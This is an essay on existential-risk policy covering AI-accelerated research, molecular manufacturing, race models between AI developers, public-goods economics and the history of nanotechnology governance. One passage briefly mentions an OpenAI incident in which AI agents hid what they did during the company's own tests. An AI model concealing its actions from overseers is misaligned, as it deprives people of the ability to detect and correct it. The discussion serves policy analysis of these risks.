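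Several dangerous technologies could therefore arrive together. Chemists discovered the first nerve agent in 1936. The atomic bomb followed in 1945, the hydrogen bomb in 1952, the intercontinental missile in 1957 and genetic engineering in 1973. If research had run ten times faster, all five would have arrived within one four-year presidential term. The future dangers MacAskill and Moorhouse list include engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones, much larger nuclear arsenals and atomically precise manufacturing, which might produce some of the others.

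Biology may also offer a route to molecular manufacturing. Living cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins from instructions in DNA, and biologists are learning to engineer some of the parts. The idea that AI would achieve molecular manufacturing quickly dates back to at least 2003, when Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* listed the mature form of the technology among those that a superintelligence would probably develop.

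If AI speeds up research, treaty negotiations would not speed up to match. A treaty would fall behind by the length of the negotiations multiplied by the speed-up in research. If talks take ten years and research runs ten times faster, the finished treaty would be a century of ordinary progress out of date. It is as if diplomats had met in 1925, the year of the Geneva Protocol against chemical and biological warfare, and finished a treaty on the weapons of 1925 a hundred years later. A threefold speed-up would still put the treaty 30 years behind, and at the tenfold rate even an emergency agreement that took two years would be 20 years behind.

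Military planning has the same difficulty. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster from 2030. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. In that scenario, before the last submarine first went to sea, detection research would already be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

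Leaders would have less time to make decisions as well as treaties. If the past century's events had all happened ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Because people would think no faster than they do now, MacAskill and Moorhouse also compare the speedup to a century in which technology arrived on its actual dates but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

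### Experiments, equipment and supply chains

Mathematics is the easiest case for AI because a computer can check a proof. Most technologies also need experiments, and some of these, such as drug trials, can't be sped up. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that laboratories need equipment and that even a good design has to go through procurement and production before it has any effect. A high-technology factory usually takes one to three years to build.

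Some researchers think AI might slow science down. Pruet and colleagues quote Kapoor and Narayanan's warning that scientists may keep wrong theories for longer if AI can get good predictions out of them. They also quote the head of Microsoft, who wants to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. They find very few measurements that could settle the question, though they think the case for a substantial speed-up is getting stronger. The mathematical results of 2026 support that case for reasoning but provide almost no evidence about laboratory work.

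MacAskill and Moorhouse take the objection seriously, but reply that simulations can replace some experiments, AI can plan the rest far more carefully, and investors would have strong reasons to pay for more equipment and for robots to run it. They also assign physical inputs a 30 per cent weight in research. If those inputs did not grow at all, a tenfold speed-up would need nearly four times as much extra thinking at the start, and thinking would then have to grow about 43 per cent faster than before. They round the total requirement up to a factor of 10,000, which is still far below ten million.

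The result depends on the formula MacAskill and Moorhouse use. In a footnote they try another, for which they thank the economist Phil Trammell. It assumes that extra researchers eventually have little useful to do but wait for experiments that must be run one after another. The speed of progress then rises only with the logarithm of research effort, so ten million times the effort makes progress about 13 times faster. If effort climbs to that level at a steady rate over ten years, the average speed-up is only about seven, and the decade brings some 70 years of progress. This formula also ignores that discoveries would keep getting harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that under it the case "no longer seems clear". A speed-up of several times looks quite plausible, but the tenfold figure is better as an illustration than as a forecast.

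Nanotechnology might not advance quickly even if technology as a whole does. One argument for fast overall progress is that even if some fields stand still, others will race ahead. That is a good argument about technology as a whole, but it doesn't show that any particular technology will advance. A century of new mathematics, for example, would not make a microscope place atoms faster. Smalley's last objection was that few reactions might work reliably by position alone, and researchers have to test each candidate on a real surface. AI could suggest better molecular tools and run many instruments at once, but the instruments would still have to be built.

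Engineered pathogens and drone swarms would probably come before a nanofactory, because both build on industries that are already large. But once the first nanofactory worked, supply chains would limit nanofactories less than almost any other product, because each one could make the next. Physical limits would delay the start of a nanotechnology build-up much more than they would slow its later growth, when power and heat would become the main limits.

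### The argument over which should come first

In 2003 Bostrom argued that, if both technologies are coming, superintelligence should arrive before nanotechnology. A well-designed superintelligence could protect people from the use of nanotechnology in war or terrorism, whereas nanotechnology would not offer similar protection from AI. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive it and then the arrival of superintelligence.

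His 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the argument better terms, which the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* summarises. A state risk comes from being in a certain situation, and it builds up for as long as the situation lasts. An asteroid impact is an example, since it is more likely to happen within a century than within a year. A step risk comes from moving to a new situation, and people face it once. If the yearly hazard rate is h, the chance that a state risk has caused a catastrophe after T years is:

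1 − e^(−hT)

At a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year, the chance of catastrophe is 9.5 per cent over ten years and 39 per cent over fifty. A world in which several states had molecular weapons and no reliable way to keep the peace would face this kind of risk, which grows over time. The arrival of superintelligence is mainly a step risk, because the danger depends on whether the first such system has the right goals.

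Let a be the chance that this step ends in an existential catastrophe. If superintelligence comes first and then removes the danger from nanotechnology, humanity survives with probability 1 − a. If nanotechnology comes T years before superintelligence, the probability is e^(−hT) × (1 − a). This is lower for any h above zero and any a below 1, so Bostrom is right on these assumptions.

The comparison depends mostly on the assumption that a, the step risk, stays the same. Twenty extra years might let researchers learn to control AI much better. Suppose they cut the step risk from 20 to 10 per cent. The chance of survival is 80 per cent with superintelligence first. With nanotechnology first, it is 74 per cent if molecular weapons carry a hazard of 1 per cent a year, but 86 per cent if the hazard is 0.2 per cent. The two orders are equally good at about 0.6 per cent a year, and nobody knows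 whether the true rate would be higher or lower. The 2008 Oxford survey's 5 per cent chance of extinction from nanotechnology weapons by 2100 is about 0.06 per cent a year if spread evenly. However, the hazard could begin only when somebody built the weapons, so the rate after that would have to be higher.

The same comparison applies to every other danger that superintelligence might remove. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) concludes that delaying AI tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all the others combined, and tends to increase it if the risk from AI is relatively low. Someone who wants AI to come before nanotechnology could therefore still want it to come slowly. In 2003 Bostrom wanted superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". But by 2014, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to his book, he thought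 the state risks of a world without it were low compared with the step risk of creating it, and this was a large part of why he did not welcome fast progress in computer hardware.

Developing nanotechnology first might not give safety research much more time in any case. Bostrom's 2003 list of uses for molecular manufacturing starts with very powerful computers, which would make superintelligence easier to build. The 20 years in the example could shrink to a few, with little reduction in a.

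A more basic problem is that AI may not arrive all at once. The argument treats superintelligence and nanotechnology as separate projects, but AI that falls well short of superintelligence can already do research. It might bring molecular weapons within reach before anyone had an AI that could defend against them, or one that people trusted to try. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue more generally that some dangers will come before a superintelligence with the right goals does, so governments cannot leave every problem for it to solve. If that happened with nanotechnology, humanity would still face the state risk Bostrom hoped to avoid, even though AI had come first.

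### What governments can still choose

Events in 2025 and 2026 have largely settled the simple question of whether AI or nanotechnology comes first, since frontier AI exists and a nanofactory does not. American private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, and Pruet and colleagues report that the largest US cloud-computing companies were spending several times that on computing infrastructure in 2025. The main experiments in mechanical chemistry, by contrast, come from a small number of researchers using microscopes. To put nanotechnology first, a government would now have to halt AI and also solve problems that chemists have argued about for decades.

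How quickly to take the remaining steps is less settled. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Under the formula, if the other existential risks add up to 0.1 per cent a year, a 14-year delay carries a risk of about 1.4 per cent, and an AI step risk of 20 per cent would need to fall by only about one percentage point to make up for it. If they add up to 1 per cent a year, it would need to fall by twelve points. Slowing AI would also slow any nanotechnology that AI would have invented, so most of the hazard during the delay would come from older threats such as nuclear war and pandemics. This makes delay look better than it does in Bostrom's original comparison, provided that people use the time to make AI safer.

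In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) now argues for moving faster, but on different grounds. He asks what would be best for people alive today, who will all die eventually if nothing changes and whom superintelligence might save. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For many settings of his models, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. But he leaves the question of how to minimise existential risk for later work, and a government that also cares about future generations would need that analysis before following his advice.

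The leading countries would have to agree to a delay, which looks unlikely as of the end of 2026. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in September that dialogue on AI must not drift toward global governance, although the Center on International Cooperation also describes a narrow agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents. The race could also increase AI's step risk. The incident at OpenAI happened in the company's own tests, and a laboratory that fears a rival has less time to find out why its agents hid what they did.

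Governments have more freedom over which problems AI research addresses. They could pay early for defences such as systems to detect new pathogens, ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air and stocks of protective equipment, all of which MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend having ready before the weapons arrive. They could also restrict the use of AI to design self-copying machines while that field is still small. A country can build most of the defences at home, but restricting research would do little good if the work moved abroad.

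## Why states acting alone do too little

A government that pays to prevent a global disaster bears the whole cost, but most of the people it protects live in other countries. This protection is a global public good because countries benefit even if they did not pay, and protecting one country does not reduce the protection of others. The theory of public goods predicts that states will supply too little of it.

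### Free riding among states and generations

Suppose a project costs 10 and is worth 100 to the world. Examples might be a network of sensors to detect self-copying machines, or a programme of research on controlling AI. If the world consists of 20 equal states, each gains 5. A state that paid for the project alone would lose 5 overall, so none does. If all 20 split the cost equally, each would pay 0.5 for something worth 5.

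More generally, a state that receives a share s of the world's benefit B will pay the cost C by itself only if:

s × B > C

In the example, a state would need more than a tenth of the benefit.

States that agree to cooperate are still tempted to break the agreement. Suppose each of the 20 states can carry out its own project of this kind. If all of them do, each pays 10 and gains 100. But if one state skips its project while the other 19 carry out theirs, it gains 95 and pays nothing. Skipping leaves a state 5 better off whatever the others do, so if every state follows its own interest, none carries out its project. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which the choices that are best for each party leave all of them worse off.

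Governments solve the problem at home by collecting taxes, but no higher authority can tax them. The Global Priorities Project points out that international law binds states only to agreements they consent to join.

The shortfall is larger because future generations would receive much of the benefit of preventing extinction but can't vote or contribute. Suppose 95 of the 100 units of benefit go to people not yet born. Everyone now alive gains only 5 in total, so even 20 states that cooperated perfectly would refuse to spend 10. Coordination can overcome free riding among states, but it can't solve this second problem unless governments also count the interests of future generations. Governments sometimes do so, and have assessed the risks of storing nuclear waste over periods of up to a million years.

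States can sometimes avoid free riding. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty limiting chemicals that damage the ozone layer, came into force in 1989, a few years after scientists discovered the damage. Nearly every state has ratified it, although no central body enforces it, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover fully by the middle of the century. It helped that the treaty restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and that industry found affordable substitutes. A country that gave up frontier AI would have no obvious substitute.

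### Whose effort counts

The 20-state example assumes that every contribution helps equally. In *Why cooperate?*, the economist Barrett classifies global public goods by whose effort determines the result. *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, from Resources, gives an example of each kind.

Limiting climate change depends on total effort, because the climate responds to the sum of all countries' emissions. Deflecting an asteroid depends on the best single effort. One country could do it for everyone, and would have reason to, because it would otherwise be destroyed too. Eradicating smallpox depended on the country that did the least. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. If health workers there had not isolated the patient and vaccinated his contacts, every country would have had to keep guarding against the disease.

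States have better incentives to supply a weakest-link good than one that depends on total effort. Each country has good reason to do its part if all the others have done theirs. But a single government that is unwilling or unable to act can undo the work of the rest.

People who worry about AI often call AI safety a weakest-link good, because a single uncontrolled superintelligence could harm everyone, however careful the other developers were. Rendall and colleagues describe a "unilateralist's curse", in which developers disagree about what is safe and the least cautious one determines the outcome.

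A numerical example suggests that the label is only partly right. Suppose ten projects each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that these risks are independent. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.98^10 = 18.3%

Now suppose nine of the projects cut their risk to 0.2 per cent and the tenth changes nothing:

1 − (0.998^9 × 0.98) = 3.75%

The nine projects' efforts remove about four-fifths of the danger, so a partial coalition is well worth having. Their efforts would have achieved nothing if safety depended only on the weakest link. The tenth project now accounts for more than half of the remaining risk. Persuading it to match the others would bring the total risk down to about 2 per cent. The other nine would have to eliminate their own risk entirely to reach that level without its cooperation.

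Some of the coalition's gain might be lost if AI researchers and customers move to the tenth project, as polluting industries tend to move elsewhere when only a few countries limit carbon emissions. But the tenth project's yearly risk would have to rise from 2 to about 17 per cent to cancel the whole gain. The bigger problem is that a total risk of 3.75 per cent a year still makes a catastrophe more likely than not within 20 years. A partial coalition therefore gives states more time to bring in the tenth project, but they eventually have to bring it in.

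Safety research is closer to a best-effort good, because one group's discovery can help every developer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares it to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for sales but share safety information. It suggests that AI developers could similarly cooperate on risk evaluations and some verification methods, which give little competitive advantage.

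*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) points out that some safety techniques also make AI more capable, so a government may want to keep them secret even though sharing them would make everyone safer. Safety research also helps only if developers use it, and a careless developer may not.

Protections against nanotechnology differ in much the same way. Defences against grey goo are closer to a best-effort good, since one well-equipped country might be able to build them for everyone. The moratorium that Freitas proposed would instead depend on the weakest link. Preventing an arms race in molecular weapons would require every state able to build a large arsenal to refrain from doing so, which Barrett treats separately as a problem of mutual restraint.

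### Why rivals race

Unlike a free rider, which only fails to reduce a danger, a competitor may have reason to increase it if taking fewer precautions helps it win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this incentive.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

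If two teams have an enmity of 1, μ is 2, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, a small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/2. A win is worth s, so the gain is sε/2. But the team would have won half the time without the cut, and the added danger in those cases creates an expected loss of ε/2. Since s can't exceed 1, the gain never exceeds the loss, and both teams take every precaution.

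If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team takes more risk because it would rarely win by being careful. Its best safety level is only half its capability. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader has to stay ahead even of a rival that drops all precautions, so its safety level equals its lead. A team that is ahead by 0.3 therefore accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

The table shows the chance of disaster that the model's formulas give when μ is 2.

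| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

As expected, less hostile teams take fewer risks, and five teams are more dangerous than two in these cases. More surprisingly, knowledge makes things worse. If the model is right, exchanging information, which is the easiest form of coordination, could do harm on its own. But Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can prevent teams from building the trust they need to reach an agreement.

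Their model also gives each team only one decision. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead let two firms speed up or slow down at any time. They wrote the paper after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies supported the idea. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

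In their model, safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's AI advances beyond that knowledge, a disaster becomes possible that would permanently end both firms' profits. If the hazard is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, restraint is in their interest and constant racing is not. In between, either racing or restraint can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. An agreement could help a great deal in this middle range, because it would only have to change those expectations.

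Hidden progress makes restraint harder in this model, the opposite of what the 2013 result might suggest. In the older model, a team that discovers a close rival can only cut its own precautions, whereas a firm in the newer one can abandon restraint if its rival does, and that prospect discourages the rival from trying. A rival that can hide its work can build a larger lead before anyone reacts. Governments that publish their AI progress without any agreement might therefore make a race worse, while the same information could help sustain an agreement.

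Whether states would keep such an agreement depends on how much they fear a catastrophe. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its opponent's, so a state that pauses alone always loses. But this measure leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to both sides, and the pessimistic conclusion follows almost automatically from that omission.

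Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, include that harm. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and measure its cost, C, against a safe victory worth 1. A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose two equal states each have an even chance of winning if they both race or both pause, a state that races alone always wins, and the loser gets nothing. If both pause, each can expect 0.5. A state that broke the pause could expect:

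0.85 − 0.15C

This is more than 0.5 only if C is below about 2.3, in which case each state races regardless of what the other does. Above 2.3, each would rather pause if it could be sure the other would too, so the main obstacle is trust.

Extinction would surely harm a country more than 2.3 times as much as victory would benefit it, but its leaders may not believe the risk is 15 per cent. If they think it is 1 per cent, they will prefer to keep the pause only if the harm is more than 49 times the benefit. Evidence about how dangerous AI is can therefore help cooperation as much as goodwill can.

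The full model also allows one state to be ahead of the other. Roussel and colleagues find cases in which the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. An agreement that satisfies the leader may therefore do nothing to restrain the other state.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

So far, states and large companies have made the dangerous decisions. Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considers what would happen if many more people could make such decisions. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no known way to put one back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or shades of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

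Nick Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, humanity will eventually reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states can't police their populations closely enough to prevent rare destructive acts, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction if they could.

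Nuclear weapons need materials that are very hard to make, but physicists did not know this in advance. Bostrom imagines that a bomb had needed only glass, metal and a battery. If a million people could have built one, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year, the chance of at least one attack would be about 63 per cent a year. If the police stopped nine attacks in ten, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent a year, but it would still be about 63 per cent over a decade. Every country would also need equally good police, since a bomber could work wherever they were weakest.

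Bostrom also describes black balls that tempt states, such as a weapon that makes it safe to strike first. The arms race Gubrud feared would be of this kind. A desktop factory that could print weapons, or a widely available AI model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, would be closer to the easy bomb.

The hypothesis supports coordination even if nobody knows which technology will be the black ball. Institutions take a long time to build, and they may be too late if governments start only after the discovery. But hardly any evidence could count against the hypothesis. Having drawn no black ball so far is compatible both with drawing one next and with an urn that contains none. New inventions can also improve defences. Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false. This is enough to justify preparing institutions that could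 act quickly, but much too weak to justify the extreme surveillance he discusses, especially since a world authority able to carry it out could become a tyranny.

### What a large state gains by acting alone

Real states are unequal, which weakens the free-riding argument. In the original example, a country that received a quarter of the benefit would gain 25 at a cost of 10, so it would pay for the project even if no other country helped.

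Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the United States should spend more on preventing catastrophes, even counting only the benefit to Americans. They propose ten years of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion. They assume these measures would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion when discounted at 7 per cent a year for ten years.

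This calculation leaves out any benefit to people in other countries. About four-fifths of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive, so the package would be worth its cost even to voters who did not care about future generations.

If this is right, free riding can't be the main reason the United States has not already bought it. The Global Priorities Project suggests another reason, which is that people respond poorly to very large numbers. In a 1992 study, three groups said they would pay $80, $78 and $88 to save 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds, respectively, from oil ponds. Politicians and voters also find it hard to take seriously a disaster that has never happened. A treaty alone would not change either tendency.

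Coordination would still matter for more expensive measures. A $1 trillion measure that achieved the same reduction in risk would be too expensive for the United States alone. It would be worth funding if other countries valued the reduction at $354 billion or more and agreed to share the cost.

The calculation also applies more to defences than to restraint. Most of the $400 billion would go on protection from pandemics, with at most about $10 billion for AI safety and governance. Molecular manufacturing is not included. A country can benefit from a stock of masks whatever its rivals buy, but if it slows its own AI programme, how much it loses depends on whether they slow down too. A large state therefore has good reason to pay for defences by itself, but much less reason to drop out of a race that its rivals may continue.

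### How wrong the guesses could be

All of these arguments depend on the risk being large enough to justify the cost, and nobody can measure the risk of something that has never happened. Shulman and Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war. Combined, these give 17 per cent over the century, or about 1.85 per cent per decade. To those who doubt such numbers, they reply that it is often enough for the risk to exceed some low value.

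How low the risk can be before the package stops being worthwhile depends on the other assumptions. Suppose the package always removes the same fraction of the risk, however large the risk is. On the cautious figures, it stops being worthwhile if the true risk is less than about 60 per cent of the estimate, which leaves very little room for error. On the figures Shulman and Thornley think more realistic, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost, so the package would still be worthwhile if the risk were 20 times smaller. If the estimates are a hundred times too high, the package as a whole is not worthwhile.

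Even allowing for that doubt, the pandemic measures would be worth their cost. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures would cost. Nobody can make a similar calculation for AI or molecular manufacturing.

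The philosopher David Thorstad, who has written several critiques of work on existential risk, disputes the high estimates. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), he argues that predictions of explosive self-improvement by AI rest on assumptions about growth that have too little support, since ideas become harder to find and progress runs into bottlenecks. Rendall and colleagues disagree but list the paper among what may be the strongest pieces on his side. They think the role of AI agents in AI engineering may already be an early stage of the process he doubts. That role is evidence that AI can speed up its own development, though it doesn't show how far the process will go.

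Thorstad's 2023 paper *High Risk, Low Reward* makes a more surprising objection. Suppose each century is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is:

v × (1 − r) / r

With a risk of 20 per cent per century, this comes to four centuries' worth of value. Removing all the risk for this century alone would raise the total to five, a gain of only one century, because the danger would return in the next. The gain is the same for any constant r, so a high risk does not make a century of safety more valuable. The benefit would be enormous only if the risk later fell to a very low level and stayed there.

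Unless protection lasts, this objection greatly reduces the share of the benefit that can be credited to future generations. It gives governments a reason to prefer lasting institutions to temporary measures. But it does not change the free-rider problem among present-day states, because they can lose billions of living people whatever happens in later centuries.

### Whether a few states would be enough

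If a handful of countries control most of a danger, they may not need the cooperation of the other 190 or so. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for parties with the resources and incentive to supply a public good whatever others contribute. The United States and China might form such a group for AI. Roussel and colleagues defend their two-country model by arguing that computing infrastructure and talent are extremely concentrated. If two countries hosted nine of the ten projects in the earlier example, an agreement between them could cut the yearly risk from 18.3 to 3.75 per cent.

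An agreement between two countries would leave some AI projects outside it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a race between two equal players but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may also be racing. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aiming at artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these projects probably lacked the resources to build a frontier model. But Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let many more groups build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. For now, a two-country agreement looks sufficient to remove most of the danger, but its value will decline as the technology becomes cheaper.

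A privileged group may also act in its own interest. Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers could set safety standards that mainly protect their technological lead, and that acting without coordination could provoke more racing. Countries outside the group would then have little reason to join when their cooperation was needed.

Molecular manufacturing could also begin in only a few places, since the first nanofactory would probably need the resources of a rich state or a large company. But one nanofactory could build the next, so the number of countries whose cooperation mattered could grow from two or three to all of them soon after the first sale. The leading states would therefore have to agree on export rules before anyone had a nanofactory to sell.

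## How nanotechnology policy narrowed to the safety of materials

Between 1999 and 2008, several small groups drafted rules for molecular manufacturing, hoping to finish them before the technology was ready. Governments adopted none of them. In the same years, governments and standards organisations set up committees on nanotechnology that still meet and publish. Those committees work on materials. They study how to name and measure very small particles, and how to find out whether they are harmful to breathe in.

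### Rules for a machine nobody had built

The earliest rules were voluntary. In February 1999 the Foresight Institute and a sister organisation, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, held a three-day workshop in Monterey, California, where Drexler and others drafted guidelines for researchers. They were still debating whether the guidelines were ready to publish when Joy's essay appeared in *Wired*. They released them two months later, as announced in *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000).

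*Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) describes the sixth draft of the guidelines, which by then had become three scorecards. Researchers, companies and governments would each rate their own compliance from 0 to 5. The main technical demand was that nobody build a replicator that could evolve or use living things as raw material. A safer machine would depend on something it could not find in nature, such as an exotic fuel, or encrypted instructions that it received by broadcast and did not store.

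The group endorsed no treaty. Jacobstein argues that a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective could leave the technology to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it, while the countries that obeyed fell behind. The guidelines were modelled on the US rules on recombinant DNA from the 1970s, which privately funded laboratories continued to follow voluntarily. But those rules covered experiments that biologists were already doing, whereas nobody was building replicators in 2000, so hardly anyone could have failed the test.

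The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small non-profit run by Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix, wanted something much stronger. In its *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003), Treder said that no existing body could manage the technology and that creating one might take twenty years. "We don't need it today," he conceded, but the technology might arrive before such a body was ready.

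*Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder 2003) explains what such an administration would control. Anyone might own a nanofactory, but it would make only approved products. Before each job, it would contact a central controller and check that the design carried a valid cryptographic signature. It could disable itself permanently if disconnected. Inventors could still create new products by combining ready-made blocks of about a billion atoms each, which would be too coarse to build another nanofactory.

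The scheme has to work almost perfectly because, as Phoenix and Treder acknowledge, anyone who defeated the controls could make an unrestricted factory and hand out copies. They also wanted the first nanofactory to be widely available, so that others would have less reason to develop their own. That might satisfy companies and hobbyists, but a government worried about a rival's arsenal would be unlikely to rely on a factory that could make weapons only with a foreign controller's permission. The plan therefore addresses misuse by individuals better than it addresses the arms race Gubrud feared.

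*Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction* (Howard, 2002) put the duties on states instead. Howard, who edited the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*, sketched two versions of an "Inner Space Treaty", where inner space means the realm of atoms and molecules. The first adapts the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 almost clause by clause. States would give up all nanotechnological weapons, authorise and supervise private research, accept liability for damage to other states, and open every facility to one another's inspectors. The second bans nanotechnology altogether. A new Organisation for the Prohibition of Nanotechnology would inspect suspected sites and could refer offenders to the UN Security Council.

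The ban would have been far too broad. In a short notice also called *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*, the Foresight Institute objected that it would stop practically all scientific and technological progress. Howard's milder version was also too broad, though less so, because it did not distinguish molecular factories from sunscreen and would have opened both to inspection. It would also have required a lot from the United States, whose Defense Department was then receiving $180 million a year for nanotechnology. Howard saw no realistic prospect of early negotiations and asked only that governments begin to discuss the danger. Gsponer (2002), in *From the Lab to the Battlefield?*, supported that request but was more concerned about what nanotechnology could contribute to nuclear weapons.

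Other proposals made less progress. Hughes (2007) records in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that the ETC Group, a campaigning organisation, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until its safety had been investigated. Treder suggested an International Nanotechnology Arms Control Treaty. In *A Nanotechnology Arms Control Treaty?*, the blogger Movanet (2007) raised the difficulty of monitoring such small weapons.

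### A treaty with almost no duties

Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester, three law professors at Arizona State University, made the most practical proposal in *A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?* (2006). They recommended a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. States that joined would report on their national activities, share research and meet regularly. A scientific committee modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change would assess risks, and campaigners and companies would have a formal role. Industry might also run a common safety programme under government oversight. The convention would initially restrict few products or none.

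The weakness is deliberate, because governments that do not know how serious a risk is will refuse specific limits but may agree to a procedure for finding out. Diplomats negotiated the UN climate convention this way in 18 months, without binding emissions cuts, and added binding cuts for industrialised countries in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. Abbott and his co-authors expected nanotechnology to be easier than climate change, since regulation would not disrupt long-established industries or require anyone to assign blame for past damage.

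They suggested that the convention might have task forces on workplaces, the environment, food and medicine, none of which would have dealt with weapons or self-copying machines. A later protocol could have covered those, but only four years after Howard's article, a nanotechnology treaty had come to mean mainly a treaty on product safety.

In *Comment on A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?*, Rejeski (2008), who directed a research project on emerging nanotechnologies at the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington, supported the idea of a convention but doubted that governments would act on it. More than 25 countries had national programmes by then, and politicians who treat a technology as a matter of national prestige are less willing to accept regulation. Rejeski thought a convention might grow out of an agreement between the United States and the European Union, pressure from companies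 that wanted one set of rules, or a series of accidents. Otherwise, he thought, governments could write nanotechnology off as a missed opportunity and try to act in time on synthetic biology. No convention followed, and Abbott and Sylvester (2010) questioned whether the idea was realistic in *Transnational Regulation of Nanotechnology*, subtitled "Reality or Romanticism?"

### What governments set up instead

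In June 2004, representatives of 25 countries and the European Union met in Alexandria, Virginia, to discuss responsible research. They held a preparatory meeting in Brussels in 2005 and full meetings in Japan in 2006 and in Brussels in March 2008. They also tried to write a short, general code of conduct, but Rejeski reports that after four years they had no binding code or agreement. The European Commission wrote its own voluntary code, but he thought the United States was unlikely to support it because the code relied on the precautionary principle.

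The technical committees did much better. The OECD's Working Party on Manufactured Nanomaterials is part of its chemicals programme, and its main instrument is a recommendation that the OECD's council adopted in 2013. The recommendation is not legally binding, but governments that accept it agree to regulate nanomaterials under their existing chemicals laws and to adapt safety tests where small size makes a difference. The OECD (2025) lists 41 adherents: its 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil and Bulgaria. China and India are not among them, although some non-adherents take part in the working party's projects.

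Fourteen adherents and the European Union replied to the OECD's survey. Most had adapted their laws, but most also thought the available tests still did not cover everything they needed. The OECD continues to fill the gaps. In July 2026 it published two more test guidelines, one for measuring how much dust a powder gives off, as the National Law Review's *OECD Issues Two New Test Guidelines for Nanomaterials* (2026) reports. These guidelines matter because OECD countries accept one another's safety data when laboratories follow them.

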